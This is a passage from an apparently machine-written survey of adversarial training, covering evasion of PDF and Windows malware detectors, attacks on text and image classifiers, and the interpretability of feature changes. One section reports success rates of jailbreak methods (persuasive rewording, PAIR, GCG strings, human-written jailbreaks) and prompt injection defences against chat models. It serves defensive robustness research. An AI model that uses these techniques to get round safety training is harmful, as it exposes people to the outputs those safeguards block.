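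The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF, then runs the result on an isolated machine to check that it is still malicious. The simulated attack changes the feature vector directly and is penalized for the squared distance it moves the vector. Tong and colleagues trained each detector by repeatedly attacking and retraining it, as Li and Vorobeychik did with spam filters, and then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The table shows the percentage of these files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector. The column for conserved features shows results for a variant of the simulated attack.

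| Detector | Ordinary training | Changed vectors | Changed vectors, conserved features fixed | Changed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training on changed vectors helped the two structural detectors a great deal but left a large gap. For PDFRate with actual feature values, it worked slightly better than training on real attacks, though the detector became less accurate on ordinary files. PDFRate with features that record only whether each value is zero withstood EvadeML without any adversarial training. The attack evidently relied on information that this coarser map discards.

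Enlarging the attack set also reduced accuracy. When Tong and colleagues cut the distance penalty for SL2013 to a tenth, the detector became slightly more robust but noticeably worse on ordinary files.

### Features the attacker has to keep

A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malware. For example, in a PDF that attacks through an embedded script, the entry that launches the script is likely to be conserved. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among the 6,087 in SL2013, seven among the 961 in Hidost and four among the 135 in the zero-or-not version of PDFRate. They then repeated the training on changed vectors but did not let the simulated adversary change these features.

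The coverage argument can't explain why this rule helps, because the rule makes S smaller and so can't make it cover more real attacks. The two-coordinate example suggests a reason. Suppose the spammer can't raise the first coordinate above 2 without ruining the message. If S is the large disc cut off at that line, it contains all three rewrites but not the legitimate email, so training no longer requires a compromise between catching the rewrites and accepting that email. In the PDF experiments, the unrestricted adversary could delete the malicious script, so the detector was trained to flag documents that were in effect harmless. Holding the conserved features fixed also improved accuracy on ordinary files, which fits this explanation.

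Statistics alone won't find the conserved features. A simple classifier restricted to eight features picked only three of them, because harmless documents may also have the features malware needs. Expert judgement is not reliable either. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript, the obvious choice, brought SL2013 to 100% but Hidost to just 53%.

A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but when set to block 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. Tong and colleagues also designed an attack that hid PDFRate's conserved features by exploiting a bug in how the detector read files. The attack always defeated the detector that used only those features, but the detector trained on changed vectors with these features fixed still caught 98% of the attacks.

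Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that the detectors hadn't trained on. One was MalGAN, which adds features to a malicious file until it looks harmless. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files caught none of the MalGAN attacks, while those trained on changed vectors with conserved features fixed caught all of them. This test somewhat favours the second group, because MalGAN was also run on vectors, on the assumption that adding the corresponding objects to a file would be easy. But the detectors trained on EvadeML's files also did badly in most tests against an attack that inserts malicious code into harmless PDFs. Training on real attacks doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks, because a program like EvadeML produces only the kinds of files that its search finds.

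*Phantomware* (2026) raises a similar concern about EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on adversarial examples. EXE-scanner's developers tested it with the same attacks that produced its training examples, so the results may not carry over to other attacks.

### Text, network traffic and Windows programs

Realistic attacks are expensive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that they took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. They compared both as training material on three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of items that each model classified correctly under a realistic attack:

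| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms and the unrealistic one introduced misspellings such as "pKorly". Training on misspellings gave some protection, but always less than training on synonyms.

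A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. The detector uses statistics such as the number of connections, the bytes sent, and the bytes per connection, which must equal the bytes sent divided by the number of connections. The unrealistic attack did not enforce such rules, and none of its examples satisfied all of them. Training on these examples still gave complete protection on this and two other botnet datasets.

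For Windows malware, training on changed feature vectors gave almost no protection against real attacks. Even training on a vector attack that obeyed all the rules the researchers had written down left the detector at 75.8%, slightly worse than before. A vector can satisfy all of those rules and still not correspond to a working program.

Training on four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples are useful only if they move inputs in roughly the same direction as real attacks, and about as far. The average cosine similarity between unrealistic changes and those made by real attacks was 0.89 and 0.92 on the two text datasets they measured, between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, and only 0.39 for malware.

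The experimental details support a simpler explanation for two of the three tasks. In the botnet test, both attacks followed gradients within the same distance limit, so the set of changes open to the unrealistic attack included every realistic one by design. In the malware test, the realistic changes were about 2,000 times as large as the unrealistic ones, measured against the distance to the nearest harmless file. The unrealistic attack therefore could not cover them, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger unrealistic changes would have worked. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradients to follow, so the researchers generated one set of training attacks on a substitute neural network.

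For the text results, the difference seems to come from variety rather than size, since the two attacks were similar in both size and direction. In the model's last layer, the misspelled reviews formed tight clusters, while those with synonyms spread much more widely.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found that training a Windows malware detector on changed feature vectors gave no protection against modified programs, and that training on modified programs gave none against changed vectors. The detector regularly adapts to new malware. Without protection, an attack on its feature vectors succeeded every time, and an attack that modifies working programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack lowered that attack's success rate, to as little as 3.2% for vectors and 5.1% for programs.

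The second failure is unsurprising, since a collection of working programs can't cover a whole ball of vectors. The first suggests that the ball didn't contain the real attacks. It is also a reason not to judge a detector's safety by attacks on its vectors. But the gap between 100% and 13% isn't due to realism alone, because the attacker who changed vectors had full access to the model, while the one who modified programs saw only its scores.

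*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for changing the feature map instead of the training, so that the map itself rules out adversarial examples. If an attacker can only increase the features that the map produces, and the detector's malware score never falls when a feature increases, then no attack can lower the score. The paper proves that every robust detector can be written as a map and a detector with these two properties.

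Another response is to reduce the computation that realistic attacks need, which looks feasible for tabular data such as customer records. *CaFA* (2025) learns from the data which combinations of values don't occur, then adjusts each altered record to avoid them. It found more workable attacks than earlier methods, and with smaller changes. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adds constraints to attacks designed for images and reports that this takes little extra time. Without the constraints, one of these attacks substantially distorted how often each value in a "State" column occurred. Both papers test attacks rather than train against them, but they weaken the argument that defenders of tabular models have to use unrealistic changes to save computation.

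### Embeddings against word replacement

Dyrmishi and colleagues' text results don't settle the matter for embeddings, because their unrealistic attack changed letters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared embedding attacks with other defences for BERT classifiers. They tested all of them against attackers who replace words with near-synonyms. The attackers could change at most 30% of the words in a news story and 10% of those in a film review. In TextFooler, the replacements come from a table of similar words, while in BERT-Attack a language model suggests them to fit the context. The table shows accuracy in percent:

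| Training | News, unaltered | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, unaltered | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Points between synonyms (DNE) | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| Embeddings, small limit (FreeLB) | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
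| Embeddings, no limit (FreeLB++) | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Training on embedding attacks without a limit protected best in three of the four tests, ahead of training on real texts with replaced words. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered texts, so the loss of accuracy in the first prediction did not occur here. This agrees with the earlier use of embedding attacks to make text classifiers more accurate.

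The usual limit seems to have been too tight. With a similar method on the news stories, raising the limit ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%. Raising it to 1 gave 45.2%, the same as having no limit. (Even with no limit, the perturbation is bounded because the training attack takes a fixed number of steps of fixed length.) The coverage argument predicts this improvement if small balls don't reach the replacement words. But a larger limit didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack on the news stories, and robustness eventually fell as the training attack took more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples then become too unlike real ones.

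DNE, a compromise between embeddings and words, lets the adversary move a word's vector only within the region spanned by the vectors of the word's synonyms, so S depends on the defender's list of synonyms. In the main test, the attackers used a different list. When Li and colleagues gave the defender the attackers' list, accuracy under TextFooler on the news stories rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. A real defender wouldn't have that list. A set built from plausible words can therefore leave out real attacks that a cruder but larger set would include.

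### Jailbreaks and mixed training

For chatbots, embedding attacks protect well against some text attacks and poorly against others. *MixAT* compares training on perturbed embeddings (CAT), training on persuasively reworded requests, and its own method, which perturbs the embeddings of the reworded requests. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Zephyr-7B:

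| Attack | No defence | Embeddings | Rewordings | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | 87.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Rewording refined over several attempts (PAIR) | 97.5 | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| Appended string of optimised tokens (GCG) | 85 | 12.5 | 55 | 12.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 100 | 0 | 57.5 | 5 |
| At least one attack, including others not listed | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 |

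Embedding training worked well against optimised strings but left many rewordings effective, while training on rewordings had nearly the opposite result. The contrast was sharper on Llama-3-8B, where embedding training cut the success rate of optimised strings from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the refined rewordings succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 67.5% without any defence.

The ball around the original embeddings contains neither appended strings nor thorough rewordings, so it can't explain this difference by itself. One possible reason is that optimised strings and embedding perturbations both come from following gradients towards a harmful answer, so they may affect the model's hidden states in similar ways. A persuasive rewording instead works by presenting the request differently. This would be a version of Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding about direction, but *MixAT* doesn't test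 it on hidden states.

*MixAT* also includes a variant that uses the same two ingredients separately. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of request x and B is the ball of allowed perturbations, the variant trains on

R(x) ∪ (x + B)

while the mixed method trains on

R(x) + B

The first set contains the rewordings and the ball around the plain request. The second has a ball around every rewording. For Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests with the first set and 15% with the second. For Llama, the figures were 37.5% and 25%. These differences amount to only three and five requests, but both favour the second set, so moving the centre of the ball to a real attack seems to help.

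*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes embedding training's protection against text attacks as considerable. This is true for optimised strings, but not always for rewordings. Training on text attacks can also protect against attacks not used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training against appended strings of one length also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

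In *SecPO*, training on text attacks protected better against prompt injection than training on embedding attacks. Training on the fixed set of text attacks brought the attack success rate down to 1.8%, while the six kinds of embedding training left it between 2.2% and 7.0%. *SecPO* uses text attacks in all its other experiments for this reason and because real attackers can only supply text.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Success is easier to define for these than for jailbreaks, because an attack on a search engine works if an irrelevant passage ends up ahead of a relevant one. They found that inserting unrelated sentences, or the search query itself, exploits weaknesses that training on embedding perturbations or word swaps doesn't cover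 well. As with jailbreaks, it helps to train on several kinds of attack. Combining embedding perturbations, misspellings, word swaps and insertions could protect better than any single method, even against the attack that method targets.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most sharply for text classifiers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests, training on real word replacements protected better than training on unrealistic changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, it usually protected less well than training on embedding attacks. Both groups used news stories and TextFooler. One obvious difference is the kind of unrealistic change, since the misspellings in Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests stay in a few clusters, while an embedding attack can move in any direction.

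The methods also differ in when the attacks are generated. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new word replacements against the current model in every round of training. The method in Li and colleagues' comparison adds texts prepared in advance, while the embedding attacks are always new. In *MixAT*, when all the training attacks came from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the model in training, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Some of the apparent advantage of embedding attacks may therefore be that they take little enough computation to renew at every step. In *SecPO*, however, training on fixed text attacks worked better than training on continually updated embedding attacks.

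Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. Tamber and colleagues ran their word-swapping attacks for up to 512 steps, because models can look misleadingly robust when attacks run for fewer steps. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues more formally that one successful paraphrase proves a model is vulnerable, but a failed search shows only that this particular search found nothing, so researchers should report how they searched. A defence that scores well against TextFooler or GCG may still fail against a rewrite that neither would have tried. Tong and colleagues' detectors failed in this way against an attack other than EvadeML.

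## Whether changes to raw features are easier to interpret

Adversarial training may protect a model even when nobody can interpret the changes it uses, so much of the case for raw features rests on what people can learn from changes to them. With named features, anyone can see how far the adversary moved each one. A small movement doesn't imply that a feature is vulnerable, although Benfield and colleagues take it as a sign of vulnerability in their regression paper.

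### The smallest change that works

Suppose a model predicts wᵀx, a weighted sum of the features, and the adversary wants to raise the prediction by c. If it pays for squared distance, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² subject to wᵀδ = c

As in Brückner and Scheffer's game, the adversary gains nothing by moving at right angles to w, so the best change has the form tw. The constraint then gives t‖w‖² = c, and the solution is

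δ = cw/‖w‖²

With w = (3, 1) and c = 10, the adversary shifts the features by (3, 1). The first feature moves three times as far because it has three times the effect on the prediction. But the second feature is the vulnerable one under Benfield and colleagues' rule, because it moved least.

Suppose an inspector followed that advice and checked the second feature carefully enough that nobody could falsify it. This would barely hinder the adversary, who would change only the first feature, by 3.33, compared with a distance of 3.16 in the original attack. Checking the first feature instead would force the adversary to change the second by 10.

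A feature can therefore move little because it has little influence. A better measure of vulnerability is how far the adversary would have to move each feature if it could change no other. For a linear model this distance is c/|wⱼ|, which is 3.33 for the first feature and 10 for the second. Here a smaller number does indicate greater vulnerability. Calculating it takes only the model's weights, so there is no need to simulate an adversary.

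The same is largely true of more complicated models, at least for small changes. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the gradient attackers follow also shows which features matter most near a given input. A small attack on raw features therefore reveals little that the model's owner could not get from the gradient. Larger attacks may reveal more, because gradients describe the model's behavior only very close to an input and are often noisy.

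### What the adversary pays for

The shift of (3, 1) also depends on charging for squared distance. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who pays

Σ aⱼ|δⱼ|

where aⱼ is the price of changing feature j by one unit. Against a linear classifier, this attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price, |wⱼ|/aⱼ. Any other feature would give less effect for the same money. If both prices are 1, the first feature moves by 3.33 and the second stays where it is. If the first feature costs four times as much to change, the adversary leaves it alone and moves the second by 10.

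The same model and the same goal can thus produce quite different tables of movements:

| What the adversary pays for | First feature moves | Second feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 3.33 | 0 |
| Largest single change | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Number of features changed | 3.33 (or 0) | 0 (or 10) |

Researchers know this problem from work on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have led a model to a different decision. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Finding such an explanation is the same mathematical problem as finding a minimal attack. *GeCo* (2021), a system for generating these explanations, combines the last three costs in the table because each prevents a different kind of unhelpful answer: one that changes too many features, changes features too much on average,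 or changes one feature too much.

The adversary's changes also depend on the units in which features are recorded. Suppose someone records the second feature in units ten times as large, so its values shrink to a tenth and its weight grows from 1 to 10. The model's predictions stay the same, but an adversary that is penalized for squared distance now moves the first feature by only 0.28 and the second by 9.2 in the old units.

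*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) demonstrates both effects on real data. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. The question was what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. These are the answers for three white students, with the grade average first and the exam score second:

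| Original | Squared distance | Squared distance, scaled | Absolute changes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search mostly changes the grade average, even to impossible values such as −1.6, because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores. When each feature is scaled by how much it varies, the search mostly changes the exam score. When the search measures absolute changes, it does not change the grade average.

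The search also gave race fractional and negative values until the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data. The search then changed the race of both black students in the sample to white under all three distances, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. It did not change the race of the white students. The researchers warn against concluding from such a result that a feature is irrelevant, and it would be equally wrong to conclude that the feature is especially vulnerable.

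Benfield and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. This removes the arbitrary units, but the most extreme values in the data then determine the scale, so a single very sweet wine can change what counts as a small movement in sugar. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call scaling by the training data "somewhat arbitrary". Such scaling might make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on the money, effort or time a change takes. For a homeowner who lies about a house, that scale would also have to include the risk of getting caught, which house-price data doesn't record.

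### When several changes work equally well

In Benfield and colleagues' regression model, the adversary pays nothing for movement as long as the cosine similarity to the original stays above a limit. Many different changes can then be equally good. Take the weights (3, 1) again and an item with features (2, 3), for which the model predicts 9. The adversary wants a prediction of 19. Two ways to get there are

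(5, 4), since 3 × 5 + 4 = 19

(3, 10), since 3 × 3 + 10 = 19

Both solutions have a cosine similarity of just over 0.95 with the original, so the limit that gave the lowest errors in the wine and house-price experiments allows both. The features move by 3 and 1 in the first solution and by 1 and 7 in the second. The rule about small movements would therefore single out the second feature in the first solution and the first feature in the second.

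The proof of such ties that Benfield and colleagues give in their BERT paper takes one best response x*, sets some feature k to zero, and makes up for it by adding

(wₖ/wⱼ)x*ₖ

to another feature j. Starting from (5, 4), this trade gives (6.33, 0). Its similarity to the original is only 0.55, and the proof allows for this by choosing a limit loose enough to admit both points. Other trades, like the one between (5, 4) and (3, 10), can also satisfy a strict limit.

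The regression paper cites this result as a reason for the pessimistic assumption. But tied solutions hurt the learner equally, so which one ends up in the table depends on the solver's starting point and path. With 11 wine measurements, the solutions that hit the target exactly generally form a ten-dimensional region. This may be one reason the two versions of the paper disagree about which wine measurement is most vulnerable.

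Reporting the smallest and largest movement of each feature across all best responses would be more informative. In the example, with a limit of 0.95, the first feature moves by between 0.9 and 3.0 and the second by between 0.9 and 7.4. These ranges overlap, so the two features can't be ranked from the game alone. Penalizing the adversary for distance would make the solution unique, but the ranking would then depend on the penalty.

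### Features that change together

Features can also depend on each other, although a table with one entry per feature suggests that the adversary can change each one separately. Among the house-price features, distance to the nearest station changed most and longitude was one of the two that changed least, but a house's coordinates determine its distance from the station. If a seller misstates the distance but gives the true coordinates, anyone with a map can detect the lie.

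An attacker who changes the real object cannot avoid the connections between its features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who needs a higher income. Moving to a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment to zero, which may count against them. Waiting for a raise increases both income and length of employment. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues more generally that one can treat the difference between two feature vectors as a list of actions only in restrictive settings, such as when the features are independent of each other.

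Correlation also makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. Then the weights (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) all give the same predictions on that data. To raise the prediction by 10 at the lowest squared distance, the adversary would shift the features by (3, 1), (2.5, 2.5) or (2.5, 0) respectively. These shifts differ only because training divided the weight differently between the two features. An adversary that had to keep the features equal would shift both by 2.5 in every case.

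One can build this into the cost. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, and the adversary pays δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the best change is

δ = cΣw/(wᵀΣw)

Suppose the penalty on an adversary's changes is the squared distance between PCA scores, after dividing each score by its standard deviation. For weights of (3, 1), a variance of 1 for each feature and a correlation of 0.9, the adversary then shifts the features by about (2.5, 2.4) instead of (3, 1). PCA can therefore help make changes to raw features more plausible, as long as it is used only to calculate the penalty and the adversary still changes the named features. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) likewise derives its distance from the distribution of the data.

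Ignoring correlations has some merit, though. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* treats features as independent, partly because people may use the explanations to look for mistakes in their records, and a clerk can easily get one number wrong and the others right. Someone lying can also falsify just one number. It is also very difficult to model accurately how features such as age, weight and number of pregnancies affect each other.

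### Pixels and generated pictures

Changes to raw features are hardest to interpret in images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each giving the amount of red, green or blue at one pixel. One can list exactly how an attack changed each number, but the overall change usually looks like noise to a person.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead let the adversary work in a learned space. They perturbed latents, the vectors in the inner layers of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from vectors. The generator works in the opposite direction to the usual feature map, so it turns every perturbed vector into a picture without a separate decoding step, although the picture may not look like anything real.

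In their most successful version, the generated picture is a small patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The attack minimises

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y′) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

Here δ is the change to the latents, and A pastes the resulting patch into photograph x at position l after a transformation t. C is the classifier under attack, y′ is the class the adversary wants, and R penalises fine-grained patterns. E averages over many photographs, positions and transformations, so the patch can't rely on the peculiarities of one image. Optional penalties make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class.

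One attack was meant to make a classifier mistake bees for flies. The patch made directly from pixels showed no recognisable objects, while the one made with the generator showed coloured balls. The balls suggested a test with a real object, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in a bee to 97% confidence in a fly. This check matters because a patch might work through a hidden pattern unrelated to what people see in it. The equivalent check for text is to insert a decoded word and run the classifier again.

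The patches were also effective attacks. In a comparison of seven methods, the one that worked purely with pixels was the least effective at fooling the classifier. The researchers then printed the ten best of 100 new patches and photographed each next to nine household objects. The classifier's average confidence in the adversary's chosen class was 31%, more than half of what the patches had achieved digitally. But the tests with pasted objects were only a proof of concept. For most of these tests, the researchers tried up to ten natural images, and they show the six photographs out of 50 on which the chosen image worked best.

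Earlier attacks had also used generators. One used a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene, and another used a network trained to represent different properties of an image in separate coordinates. According to Casper and colleagues, these attacks were limited to small classifiers and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and faces.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested more rigorously whether people can interpret such patches in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults in an image classifier by tampering with its training data. One fault made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They then showed 1,000 people images produced by nine methods and asked them to pick the cause of each fault from eight options. Of the seven existing methods, which included ordinary pixel patches, perturbing a generator's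 latents did best on average. But no method led people to the right answer more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked for faults triggered by an image's visual style. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of tampering tends to create unusually strong associations.

The same study tested 16 tools that highlight the pixels most responsible for a classifier's decision. Even on images that contained the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple program that marks edges. Knowing which raw coordinates matter evidently helps people little when they don't think in those coordinates.

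One of the study's new methods generates an adversarial patch, searches a collection of natural images for those with the most similar embeddings, and keeps the ones that fool the classifier best. This resembles decoding a perturbed vector to the nearest word, except that the method also tests whether the decoded version still fools the classifier. The method was among the best in the trial with people.

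### Where raw changes can be checked

Changes to raw features are most useful when there are few features, each has a name, and someone can change one without changing the rest. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* comes close to this with a neural network that predicts diabetes risk from eight measurements. The search penalized absolute changes and kept every value within the range in the training data. For one woman, it found that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a risk score of 0.51. A doctor can judge whether that value is plausible for her and what might cause it without knowing anything about the network.

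The wine and house-price data have few features, all named, but many of them depend on each other. For example, fermenting wine for longer lowers its sugar and raises its alcohol. An expert could allow for this when reading a table of the adversary's changes, provided the table also listed the penalty for each change.

Named features also make errors easier to find, such as the impossibly large movements in the wine chart. A movement of 500 along an unnamed embedding coordinate might not seem odd to anyone.
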